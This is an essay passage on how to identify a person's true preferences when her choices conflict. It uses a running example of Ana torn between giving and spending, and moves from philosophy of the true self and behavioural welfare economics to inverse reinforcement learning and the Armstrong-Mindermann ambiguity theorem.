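In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. The adults around Huck have taught him that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he believes them. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim, then scolds himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right. Later he writes to Jim's owner but tears up the letter, although he expects to go to hell for it.

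Huck judges that he should turn Jim in, and when he first fails to do it, he wishes he had been firmer. On theories that identify the self with the desires a person endorses, his sympathy for Jim therefore seems to be a force that overcomes his real values, like the squash player's urge to hit his opponent with his racket. But most readers think his sympathy shows him at his best.

Watson's remark about upbringing only partly fits Huck's case. Huck's views about slavery do come from his upbringing, but he sincerely thinks the case against him is sound, whereas the woman with a horror of divorce no longer sees any justification for it. Defenders of ideal advice have a better answer. If Huck's moral views depend on false beliefs about Black people, an informed Huck would probably want the actual Huck to protect Jim. This works only if his mistake is about facts, because a Huck who knew all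 the facts and still held to the morality of his town would advise him to write the letter.

In 1999, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used Huck's case to argue instead that a person deserves more credit for a good action, and more blame for a bad one, the better the attitudes behind it fit into her whole personality. An attitude fits well if it is deep and does not conflict with her other deep attitudes. Her reflective judgements are part of her, but they don't automatically represent her better than her other attitudes do. Huck's concern for Jim has grown over their time together and affects much of what he does, so it belongs to him even though he can't defend it. The mother's urge to drown her child is neither deep nor connected with the rest of her personality, so Arpaly and Schroeder can agree with Watson that it does not represent her.

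This is a theory of praise and blame, and using it to decide what someone values takes a further step. That step is plausible because, if feelings are partly responses to what matters, a person's sympathy may be a response to something her principles leave out. Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, also gives emotions a role in determining what people value.

For Ana, the whole-self view means looking beyond her January statement and bank record to the rest of her life. If she lends money to friends without asking for it back, or lies awake after watching the news, her ideal fits how she lives, and the coats may be the exception. If she is otherwise careful with money and indifferent to strangers, the ideal looks more like a yearly ritual. Huck's example also suggests that a considered ideal can be worse than the behaviour that contradicts it. If Ana's considered principle were that the poor deserve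 what they get, and she kept giving to beggars against her better judgement, few people would want her assistant to enforce the principle.

The whole-self view is harder on people who are trying to change. White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, discusses Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologising when she has done nothing wrong but still does it when tempers rise. Because her old habit is deeper than her new resolution, the view seems to imply that the habit better reflects who she is. White distinguishes how Samantha thinks of herself from how situations look to her. She already thinks of herself as someone who stands her ground, but a tense conversation still looks to her like one that calls for an apology. White thinks neither people's actions nor their aspirations fully capture who they are.

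White also distinguishes Samantha from people who say "that's not who I really am" but have no interest in changing. Both may sound sincere just after a lapse, so an observer has to watch what they do next. Returning the coat or taking a different route home on the next payday would be evidence that Ana wants to change.

### Which self do people call true?

Many of these arguments ask readers to consider an example and decide which desire is really the person's own. Psychologists have studied how people decide this. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. These judgements depended on the observers' own values, so liberals and conservatives could disagree about which behaviour reflected the same person's true self. Whether the behaviour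 came from a belief or a feeling made little difference. *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values* (Kim, Christy and colleagues, 2018) describes the belief that true selves are morally good as widespread.

The supplement to *The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports an experiment on "authentic preferences" with about 1,200 participants. They considered cases in which they or someone else felt torn, with the gut favouring an action and the head opposing it, or the reverse. Some actions were neutral, such as buying a sandwich, and others were bad, such as stealing one. Participants rated whether the person truly preferred to act, with 4 meaning no true preference and higher numbers meaning a preference for acting. The average was 3.98 for neutral actions and 2.63 for bad ones, a large difference (d = 0.91). Whether the gut or the head favoured the action mattered much less.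 The average was 3.44 when the gut favoured it and 3.18 when the head did (d = 0.18).

Participants also said what had revealed the true preference. Their answers about stealing a sandwich changed with which side opposed the theft:

| What revealed the true preference | Head favoured stealing | Gut favoured stealing |
|---|---|---|
| The gut | 40% | 25% |
| The head | 15% | 37% |
| It was the right thing to do | 41% | 36% |
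| Something else | 4% | 2% |

People tended to treat whichever part of the mind had objected to stealing as the true self. Yet when the researchers asked another 200 people in general terms what reveals a true preference in a moral decision, 56% chose gut instinct, 30% chose careful thought and only 11.5% chose whatever is good or right. Their general view of the true self seems not to match how people judge particular cases.

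Some of these results have a more charitable explanation. Most people don't want to steal, so guessing that a stranger would rather not steal is reasonable even without any belief in a good true self. Participants were also less willing to say that they themselves truly preferred bad behaviour (2.31) than that others did (2.95), which might be self-flattery or self-knowledge. These explanations account less well for liberals and conservatives disagreeing about whether the same behaviour shows the true self, though each side may be assuming that other people are like them.

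Other findings suggest that common sense does not clearly favour reflection. Oktar's *Deciding to be authentic* reports that people favour intuition over deliberation when a choice should express the true self. Across 11 studies with 3,264 participants, *True to which self?* found that the more people relied on reason rather than feelings, the more satisfied they were with resisting temptation. So if Ana felt better after giving than after shopping, that might partly reflect whether she generally relies on reason or feelings. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) argue that people also use feelings of authenticity as a cue to whether they are living up to their culture's idea of a good life. If that is right, Ana may feel most herself in January partly because her culture admires generosity.

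This is awkward for Frankfurt and Watson, because in their most persuasive examples the rejected desire is to kill a son, drown a child or take a harmful drug. Readers may agree that the desire is alien to the person who has it only because they think it is bad. Suppose instead that a father has resolved to disown his son for marrying outside the faith. He feels tenderness when he sees his son, is ashamed of it, and does all he can to suppress it. As in Frankfurt's example, he is trying to suppress a desire he rejects, but I doubt many readers would say he has no reason to embrace his son.

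The case for giving people better information depends less on such intuitions. Once someone tells the woman that her glass contains bleach, she can see her mistake by her own standards, and nobody has to decide which of her desires is the true one.

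## Is there a consistent preference beneath inconsistent choices?

Many economists have hoped that most inconsistent choices are mistakes, like reaching for the bleach, that people would recognise once someone pointed them out. Correcting these mistakes would leave consistent preferences for an adviser or a government to satisfy. This hope has shaped behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict. Ana's choices are hard to treat as this kind of mistake, because she already knows that she says one thing in January and does another on payday.

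### Present bias

Suppose giving the money away is worth 8 to Ana and spending it is worth 7. The enjoyment of spending comes immediately, but the satisfaction of giving comes later, and she multiplies the value of anything that comes later by 0.6.

| When Ana chooses | Value of giving | Value of spending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On payday | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 7 | Spend |
| A month earlier | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | Give |

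As in the example of the fruit and the chocolate, an extra weight on the present is enough to reverse the choice.

Economists call this present bias. In their usual model, a person values a plan at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the benefit she feels now, u₁ the benefit she feels one period later, and so on. Here δ is a fixed discount for each period of delay, as in Samuelson's model, while β applies once to everything that isn't immediate. Ana's β is 0.6, and her δ is 1 to keep the sums simple. Her lead for giving a month ahead is only 0.6, so if the form for the standing order cost her more than that in immediate bother, she would leave it unsigned.

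Many economists who use this model judge welfare by the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1 and changes nothing else. By this criterion, giving scores 8 and spending scores 7 on every date, so Ana is worse off each time she buys a coat.

One objection is that setting β to 1 assumes the extra weight on the present is an error, which is the point in dispute. One defence is that Ana prefers giving when she looks ahead from any earlier month and prefers spending only on the day itself, so the large majority of her perspectives favour giving. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that the result depends on what one counts. If Ana makes one resolution a year and faces twelve paydays, she favours spending on more occasions than she favours giving. They add that a person may judge best on an unusual occasion, and that people may understand their needs most accurately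 when those needs are immediate and concrete.

The values of 8 and 7 are also part of the model, and nobody has observed them. An observer sees only that Ana favours giving in advance and spends on the day, and other numbers fit that equally well. Suppose she doesn't discount the future at all. Giving is always worth 5 to her and the coat is worth 7, but from a month away she pictures the coat poorly and values it at 4. She makes exactly the same choices, except that now the January judgement is the mistaken one. (Machines that infer values from behaviour face the same ambiguity.)

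### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal, published in final form in 2009, does not require a theory of what goes on in Ana's head. They suggest that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses each when both are available, neither counts as better, and her adviser has to accept the ambiguity.

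*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and said what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. A student who valued the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller would prefer the mug to $2, and $10 to the mug, whether or not she already had it. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the mug is therefore better for her than $2 and worse than $10. It is neither better nor worse than $5, because she would keep the mug if she already had it and take the money if she didn't.

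The rule also works for the stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she takes A when the dealer lays out all three. She never chooses B when A is available, so A counts as better than B, and B counts as better than C for the same reason. But she chooses C over A from the pair and A from the full set, so neither counts as better than the other, and the ranking has no circle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a circle, provided that the person chooses something from every set. If every stamp in a set counted as worse than another in that set, she could not choose any of them when she saw them all.

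Ana's two options conflict in the same way as the mug and $5. She gives when she decides a month ahead and spends when she decides on payday, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. With her weight of 0.6, it would rank them only if giving were worth less than 7, because she would then spend on either date, or more than about 11.7, because she would then give on either date. If her weight were 0.95, the rule would fail to rank them only if giving were worth between 7 and about 7.4. A small bias therefore creates little ambiguity in a simple choice like this one. In a plan with many short steps, the bias can enter at each step, and Bernheim and Rangel think their rule may be able to judge short-term procrastination but not saving for retirement.

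Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the features of an option from the circumstances of the choice by asking what would stay the same if somebody else did the choosing. The coat is just as warm when Ana's assistant buys it, so warmth is a feature of the coat. The moment when Ana decides has no equivalent when he decides for her, so it is a circumstance of the choice. By the same test, an Amsterdam office worker's hunger when the snack arrives is part of what he is choosing, while his hunger when he orders it is a circumstance of the choice. Without this distinction, someone could treat "giving, as decided in January" and "giving, as decided in the shop" as different options and deny that the two decisions conflict. Bernheim and Rangel argue that an adviser who accepted this could learn nothing from either decision.

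### Which choices can an adviser set aside?

An adviser who ignored Ana's payday choices would conclude that giving is better for her. If he ignored her January choices instead, he still couldn't conclude that spending is better, because she gives on one payday in ten. He would also need a reason to ignore that payday, such as that month's bonus.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an adviser to set a choice aside when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In one of their examples, a man picks the first of two options when someone describes both aloud, and the second when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark or he is blind, the choice he made when both were described aloud is the better guide. In another, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel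 have also argued that drug use damages the brain system that learns which cues predict a reward. They would therefore disregard the choices addicts make when those cues are present.

None of this obviously applies to Ana, who knows what the coat costs and what the charity does. If a sale sign had misled her about the price, an adviser could give less weight to her choice that month. But if he did the same for every payday because shops are tempting, he would be assuming that the long view is right, as the long-run criterion does.

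Ana could hardly give a neutral ruling on which of her choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel argue that she can choose between deciding early and deciding on the day only if she makes that choice early. She would then be answering from the same distance as when she made the January judgement. Asking her to choose between those choices in turn would start the same regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's higher-order desires.

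Bernheim and Rangel find one argument that favours the early view without calling the later one a mistake. Suppose an adviser counts only decisions that settle a whole plan at one moment, and ignores those that people make in stages. The best plan is then the one that the person prefers at the very beginning. Her later selves might object, but their choices cannot show it. If Ana spent June wishing she had bought the coat in March, no choice would reveal her regret, because she can no longer choose what happened in March. This gives the long-run criterion some support, but only because nobody can observe whether the later selves would disagree.

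### The inner rational agent

Other economists are more confident that they can identify mistakes. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the approach famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*, which recommends arranging choices to make people better off by their own standards. They count a decision as bad if a person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls correcting preferences in this way "preference purification".

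By that standard, Ana seems to make a mistake every payday, because she lacks self-control. But perfect self-control would only let her carry out whatever she had decided. She could use it to walk past the shop, or to ignore her guilt and enjoy the coat. Saying that she would use it to give assumes that her wish to give should take priority.

Infante and colleagues object more broadly that preference purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. Psychologists can explain how attention, memory and temptation affect what people choose, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would arrive at its preferences. One candidate for this agent is the slow, deliberate thinking that Kahneman calls System 2. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and may mainly assist it. There is no particular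 reason to expect System 2, working alone, to produce a consistent ranking of everything.

They illustrate the point with Joe, an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake and fruit is nearer the front in a cafeteria. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control, so he knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. They ask whether SuperReasoner would choose the same dish wherever the staff had put it.

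SuperReasoner would choose the same option whatever the layout if he could work out that it was better. But no rule of logic determines how much pleasure is worth how much health, so his reasoning may not settle the choice. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front. If he follows it, he makes no error of reasoning, and his choices depend on the layout just as Joe's do. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking where he had none, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had held it all along.

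The argument depends on there being some options that reasoning can't rank, and Hausman accepts that sound reasoning need not rank every pair. But many mistakes involve options that it can rank. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the price list confused him, he has made a mistake by any reasonable standard, as Infante and colleagues agree. Price determines which tariff is better, but nothing comparable determines whether cake is better than fruit.

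Hausman's reply to them gives Joe more of a character, as DesRoches recounts in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*. This Joe cares in general about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so Hausman thinks it fair to say that he truly prefers the fruit. Infante and colleagues answered that Joe may also value life's small pleasures and think there is a place for spontaneity. In front of the cake, he may weigh all of this and decide that today is a day for cake. In front of the mirror, he may weigh the same things and regret it. Hausman has to show that Joe reasoned badly in the cafeteria, and the regret alone doesn't show that, because Joe's attention is just as selective at the mirror. (DesRoches himself looks for true preferences in lasting commitments and the plans that people build on them.)

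Hausman's reply still improves on appealing to an imaginary perfect reasoner, because it relies on facts about Joe that a friend could check. If Joe regrets the cake almost every time and hardly ever regrets the fruit, that is some evidence about which is better for him. Hausman doesn't need proof, because he treats people's preferences only as evidence of what is good for them, and that evidence can be good even if they have no complete ranking of the options.

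In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends preference purification differently. He argues that it can do without an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). This removes the doubtful psychology. But Ana's attitudes would fit together either if she gave every month or if she stopped thinking that she ought to.

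Sunstein and Thaler also had a practical argument that the critique doesn't refute. Somebody has to decide what goes at the front of the counter, and if Joe has no settled preference, the manager has none to follow and can't avoid influencing him. She may put the fruit there because it is healthier, but she can't say that she is helping Joe avoid a mistake by his own standards.

Infante and colleagues accept that people who act for others sometimes need a consistent ranking of preferences. Their example is a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risk contradict each other. The doctor may make the answers consistent to reach a decision, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred. Ana's assistant could similarly settle on giving away half of what she promised, as long as it treats this as a workable compromise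 rather than a finding about her.

### Letting people repair their own choices

The critics and defenders of preference purification could both learn something from showing people their inconsistencies and letting them decide what to do. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself in 1954, using two pairs of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais had devised. Infante and colleagues retell the story. In each gamble, Savage would draw one of a hundred numbered tickets:

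| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage had first seen the gambles as probabilities, without the tickets. Like many people, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because he would rather have a certain fortune than take a small risk of getting nothing. He also preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 because a 10% chance of the larger prize seemed better than an 11% chance of the smaller one. Together, these preferences broke his own axioms, the rules of consistency from which he had derived expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes within each pair, so his choice should depend only on the first eleven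 tickets, and on those the two pairs are identical.

Savage then asked himself whether he would exchange a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. He could have restored consistency just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with his going by the comparison he felt surest about, but they deny that it led him to the one correct answer.

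In a laboratory experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*) first gave participants an incentive to say truthfully which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their lottery choices to fit. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 2019 working paper goes further, reporting that a majority did this and concluding that most of the violations in the sample were mistakes.

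People may simply approve of any rule an experimenter shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered six control axioms. Sixty percent of participants selected all six real axioms, while 64.5% selected none of the controls. Fewer than 1% selected all twelve, so most people were evidently not approving every rule, although about a third accepted at least one control.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball developed a more direct procedure for separating people's preferences about risk from their mistakes. Participants made hypothetical choices in a survey, and the researchers then showed them which of those choices violated the axioms of expected utility theory. They split each conflict into steps small enough to make it self-evident, then let people choose again. This deals with the worry that people might keep an inconsistency only because they haven't understood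 it, but it also makes fairly clear which answers the researchers consider a problem.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, got a very different result from a similar design. They asked people about both axioms and gambles, then let them revise either when the two conflicted. In the behaviour they could interpret clearly, roughly 70% of the violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes, but they could clearly classify just under half of the participants, so these shares may not hold for everyone. A later version of the paper (2026) suggests that earlier experiments all involved some "education" or "preaching", including Nielsen and Rehbeck's, which introduced people to the logic of the axioms before asking whether they endorsed them.

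When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people explicit arguments for the axioms in 1974, violations persisted. The way an experimenter displays the gambles may matter too. Savage's table makes it easy to see that ticket 1 would pay $500,000 under Gamble 1 and nothing under Gamble 2, which might matter to someone who hates regret. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices Are Mistakes*, a conference abstract, describes a test of whether making such connections visible changes what people regard as a mistake. If it does, a clearer display does more than help people see a preference they already had.

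These experiments show that some people break rules they want to follow, and correct their choices when they get the chance. For them, preference purification doesn't require an imaginary inner agent, because they make the correction themselves. It is harder to say whether the revised choice reflects a preference they had all along or one they formed while reconsidering. If they already had it, they should end up with the same choices whichever conflict the experimenter shows them first and however the gambles appear on the page. They should also still make those choices a month later.

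Unlike people whose choices between lotteries conflict, Ana already knows about her conflict, so pointing it out isn't enough. A researcher could still adapt the method by recruiting many people like her, showing them the ideals they stated in January beside their bank records, and asking them to change whichever they think is wrong. Half would do this in January and half on payday with the money in hand. If both groups mostly kept the ideal and changed their spending plans, that would be good evidence that the ideal reflects a stable preference. If the January group kept the ideal and the payday group changed it to fit their spending, the exercise would only have reproduced the original conflict.

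Even a stable answer would not show that the ideal was a good one. The axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with each other, but they allow any goal. Ana would satisfy them if she gave every month, or if she never gave again and stopped promising to.

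## Why can a learning system not read values off inconsistent behaviour?

A researcher who compares Ana's bank record with her January statement can ask her which one she wants to change. A system that only observes her spending has to infer which payments were mistakes, and that requires an assumption that isn't in the record.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes), and the system searches for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took up in 2000, the system is given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Copying the behaviour would be easier, but a system that copied a clumsy driver would also drive clumsily. A system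 that had inferred where the driver was trying to go could get there more smoothly, or find its way through a town she had never visited.

### Three Anas with the same record

To infer a reward function from behaviour, the system needs a model of how a person turns what she wants into what she does, which researchers call the planner. The simplest planner always picks the best option, but it can't explain why Ana donates one month and spends the next if her values stay the same. Researchers therefore usually assume that people pick better options more often. In the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option worth u is proportional to e^(αu). When α is zero, she chooses at random, and as α grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

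With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other are e raised to α times the gap in value. Only this product affects the odds, so an observer can set α to 1 and measure value in matching units. Ana spends in nine months out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. At least three models produce those odds:

| Model of Ana | What she values | How she chooses on payday | Odds of spending |
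|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy but rational | Spending, by 2.2 | Picks the better option more often | e^2.2, about 9 to 1 |
| Perverse | Giving, by 2.2 | Picks the worse option more often | e^2.2, about 9 to 1 |
| Present-biased | Giving at 8, spending at 7 | Multiplies later benefits by 0.6, then picks what looks better more often | e^(7 − 4.8) = e^2.2, about 9 to 1 |

An assistant who wanted to give Ana what she values would buy her coats under the first model and send money to charity under the other two. Watching a hundred more paydays would not help it choose between the models, because they all predict the same behaviour. The perverse model seems silly only because we believe that people don't usually seek out whatever they like least. That belief is sensible, but it comes from outside Ana's bank record.

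Even an observer who knew that Ana multiplied later benefits by 0.6 could not tell from her payday choices whether she valued giving or spending more. Valuing giving at 3 and spending at 4 would produce the same odds of each choice as valuing giving at 8 and spending at 7.

An observer could learn more from decisions that Ana makes a month ahead. The present-biased Ana then favours giving by 0.6, so she should choose it about 65% of the time. The noisy Ana and the perverse Ana should still give only 10% of the time. If the real Ana gave in about two-thirds of these early decisions, the observer could discard both. But an Ana who doesn't discount, and only pictures a distant coat poorly, would still fit the choices. If giving is worth 5 to her and the coat seems worth 4.4 a month ahead and 7.2 on payday, she has the same odds of giving as the present-biased Ana on both dates.

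### The planner-reward theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that more observation can't remove this kind of ambiguity. They call what a person would do in every situation her policy, and they suppose that the system already knows it perfectly, so that the problem can't come from a shortage of data. They describe the person as a pair, a reward function and a planner. A pair is compatible with her policy if the planner turns the reward function into that policy.

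The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy is enough to prove this. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with her valuing charity, coats or anything else. Regret is how far an outcome falls short of the best one available. Whatever the system does, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

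Scientists face a similar problem, because many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simpler ones. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on the website GreaterWrong, points out that when two theories always make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative odds. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions, but it matters a lot in Ana's case because the assistant would act differently depending on which model it accepted.

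Armstrong and Mindermann's less obvious claim is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue in three steps:

1. Every compatible pair already contains the policy, because a short program can run the planner on the reward function and write down the result. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
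2. Some absurd pairs contain little besides the policy. In one, Ana values nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, she wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and always succeeds. In a third, she hates doing exactly those things and always picks what she hates most.
3. A sensible account of Ana has to contain more than her policy, because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. A rule that favours the simplest pair will therefore favour an absurd one.

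Favouring simpler programs also doesn't help a learning system distinguish a sensible account of what Ana wants and how she pursues it from the opposite account. Reversing both parts leaves her behaviour the same and lengthens the program by little more than two minus signs.

The first two steps are nearly impossible to dispute, though they depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stood for the right answer about Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems fair. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

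They call the third step a conjecture. To support it, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that views about which behaviour is rational differ between cultures, and that even one person's views change over time. If so, an account of Ana's mistakes also contains information about whoever is judging them.

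Looking at how a person reaches her decisions might reveal more about her values than her actions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and be going by the odds, or she may think his confidence means he has the better hand and want to flatter him by letting him win. These opposite desires produce the same action. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

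This only works if the names in the program are accurate, and neurons have no names. Brain scans might one day show that Ana's wish to give and her wish for a coat arise in different ways, but somebody would still have to decide which process counted as valuing and which as temptation.

### A complete record

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made a related argument in 2015. He described an "easy" version of the problem, in which the system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought even this version was far from solved.

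Ana's table would show whether she would sign a standing order that a friend had filled in for her, and what she would do if someone showed her the charity's results in private. Hanson and Yudkowsky could look up the outcome of Hanson's test instead of guessing. But if Ana would keep the money and feel guilty, they could still disagree about what the guilt showed.

Christiano had a further reason for pessimism. Machine learning researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Ana would reproduce her mistakes too. To do better than Ana, a system has to leave those mistakes out, so its success depends on its model of what a mistake is. Christiano wrote that this model "isn't an afterthought", and making predictions more accurate doesn't help to choose it. He thought the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is trying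 to achieve was reproductive success, which is not the kind of answer researchers were looking for.

He accepted that simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. He doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences affect everything else people care about.

### Building in a known bias

Psychologists and economists already know a good deal about the mistakes people make, and a programmer can build some of it into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its system used a person's actions to infer which combinations of values, beliefs, discount rate and noise were likely.

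The people in the examples walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The system infers that she either chooses very erratically or is "naive", meaning that she doesn't foresee her own temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", so she avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the cafe.

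In another example, someone eats doughnuts twice and goes to the cafe once, taking the long route. A system that allowed only for random error would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' system gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because her detour makes most sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. If Ana took a different street home on paydays, a system like this could learn more from her route than from several months of bank statements.

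The evidence that the system judges people correctly is weaker. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same three lunches, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is close to both the system's answer and an even split. When other participants saw a single walk and knew nothing about the person's past, they more often explained it by a mistaken belief or an ordinary preference than by temptation. For example, Beth might have been walking towards a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

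Human opinion is also an awkward standard, because the judges can't see the walker's values either. Evans and colleagues said that finding other standards was a priority for later work.

The system's designers also assumed the disputed long-run criterion when they defined its output as what a person would prefer without discounting. The system can find evidence that temptation explains Ana's spending, but the designers decided beforehand that a tempted choice doesn't show what she prefers.

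### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a system that assumes the wrong one can badly misjudge what a person values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because he underestimated the work. A system that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing at night and delete the draft so that he could write it again.

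Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour. Because of the theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows what she wants in some of those tasks, or that she is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the observed behaviour.

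They tested the methods on simulated people moving through random mazes. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type came in versions with and without random errors, making twelve in all. The first column of results below shows the average share of the available reward a system earned when it acted on the values it had inferred. The second shows how often it correctly predicted the perfect planner's moves in new mazes.

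| How the system modelled the planner | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed that people choose optimally | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed that people are noisy but rational | 80% | 60% |
| Learned it, knowing what people wanted in some tasks | 90% | 62% |
| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learned it without either assumption | 3% | 72% |

The last method predicted moves best but was almost no use for working out what anyone wanted. It also earned the same 3% with all twelve types of simulated person. This suggests that the network had learned to predict moves without using the reward function at all, like the absurd model in which Ana values nothing and acts from habit. The theorem had shown that a system could go wrong in this way.

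Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned poorly. For simulated people who chose optimally, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned ones. Shah and colleagues judged in 2019 that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. Better networks could reduce the loss, but learning the bias would still require one of the two assumptions.

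Neither assumption is neutral about what Ana values. If a system assumes that her choices are close to optimal, it will tend to conclude that she values spending, because she spends in nine months out of ten. If it starts from tasks in which it already knows what she wants, someone must have told it, and that person will have relied on either what she does or what she says.

### When a bias helps

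Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrational people can reveal more about their values than rational people do, provided that the observer has the right model of their irrationality.

Perfectly rational people with different values often do the same thing. A perfectly rational Ana who preferred spending would spend every month, whether she preferred it by 0.1 or by 10. An observer can estimate the gap in value between the two options from how often the noisy Ana lapses. A known present bias can help too. If an observer knew that Ana multiplied later benefits by 0.6 and valued spending at 7, seeing her give on a payday would be strong evidence that she valued giving at more than 7, and probably at more than about 11.7.

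In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges in the same place whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake if she cares a lot about speed and merges if she doesn't. The system learned about half of what there was to learn about the simulated driver's values when she looked only three steps ahead, and almost nothing when she looked seven steps ahead. In simpler random environments, all but one of the biases they tested were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains and losses.

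The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' system treated biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. A model with the right type of bias often beat the noisy model, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. These results come from simulations because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers could check a system's conclusions about a real person only if they knew what she really values, and they would have to learn that from her behaviour or her statements.

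### How accurate does the model have to be?

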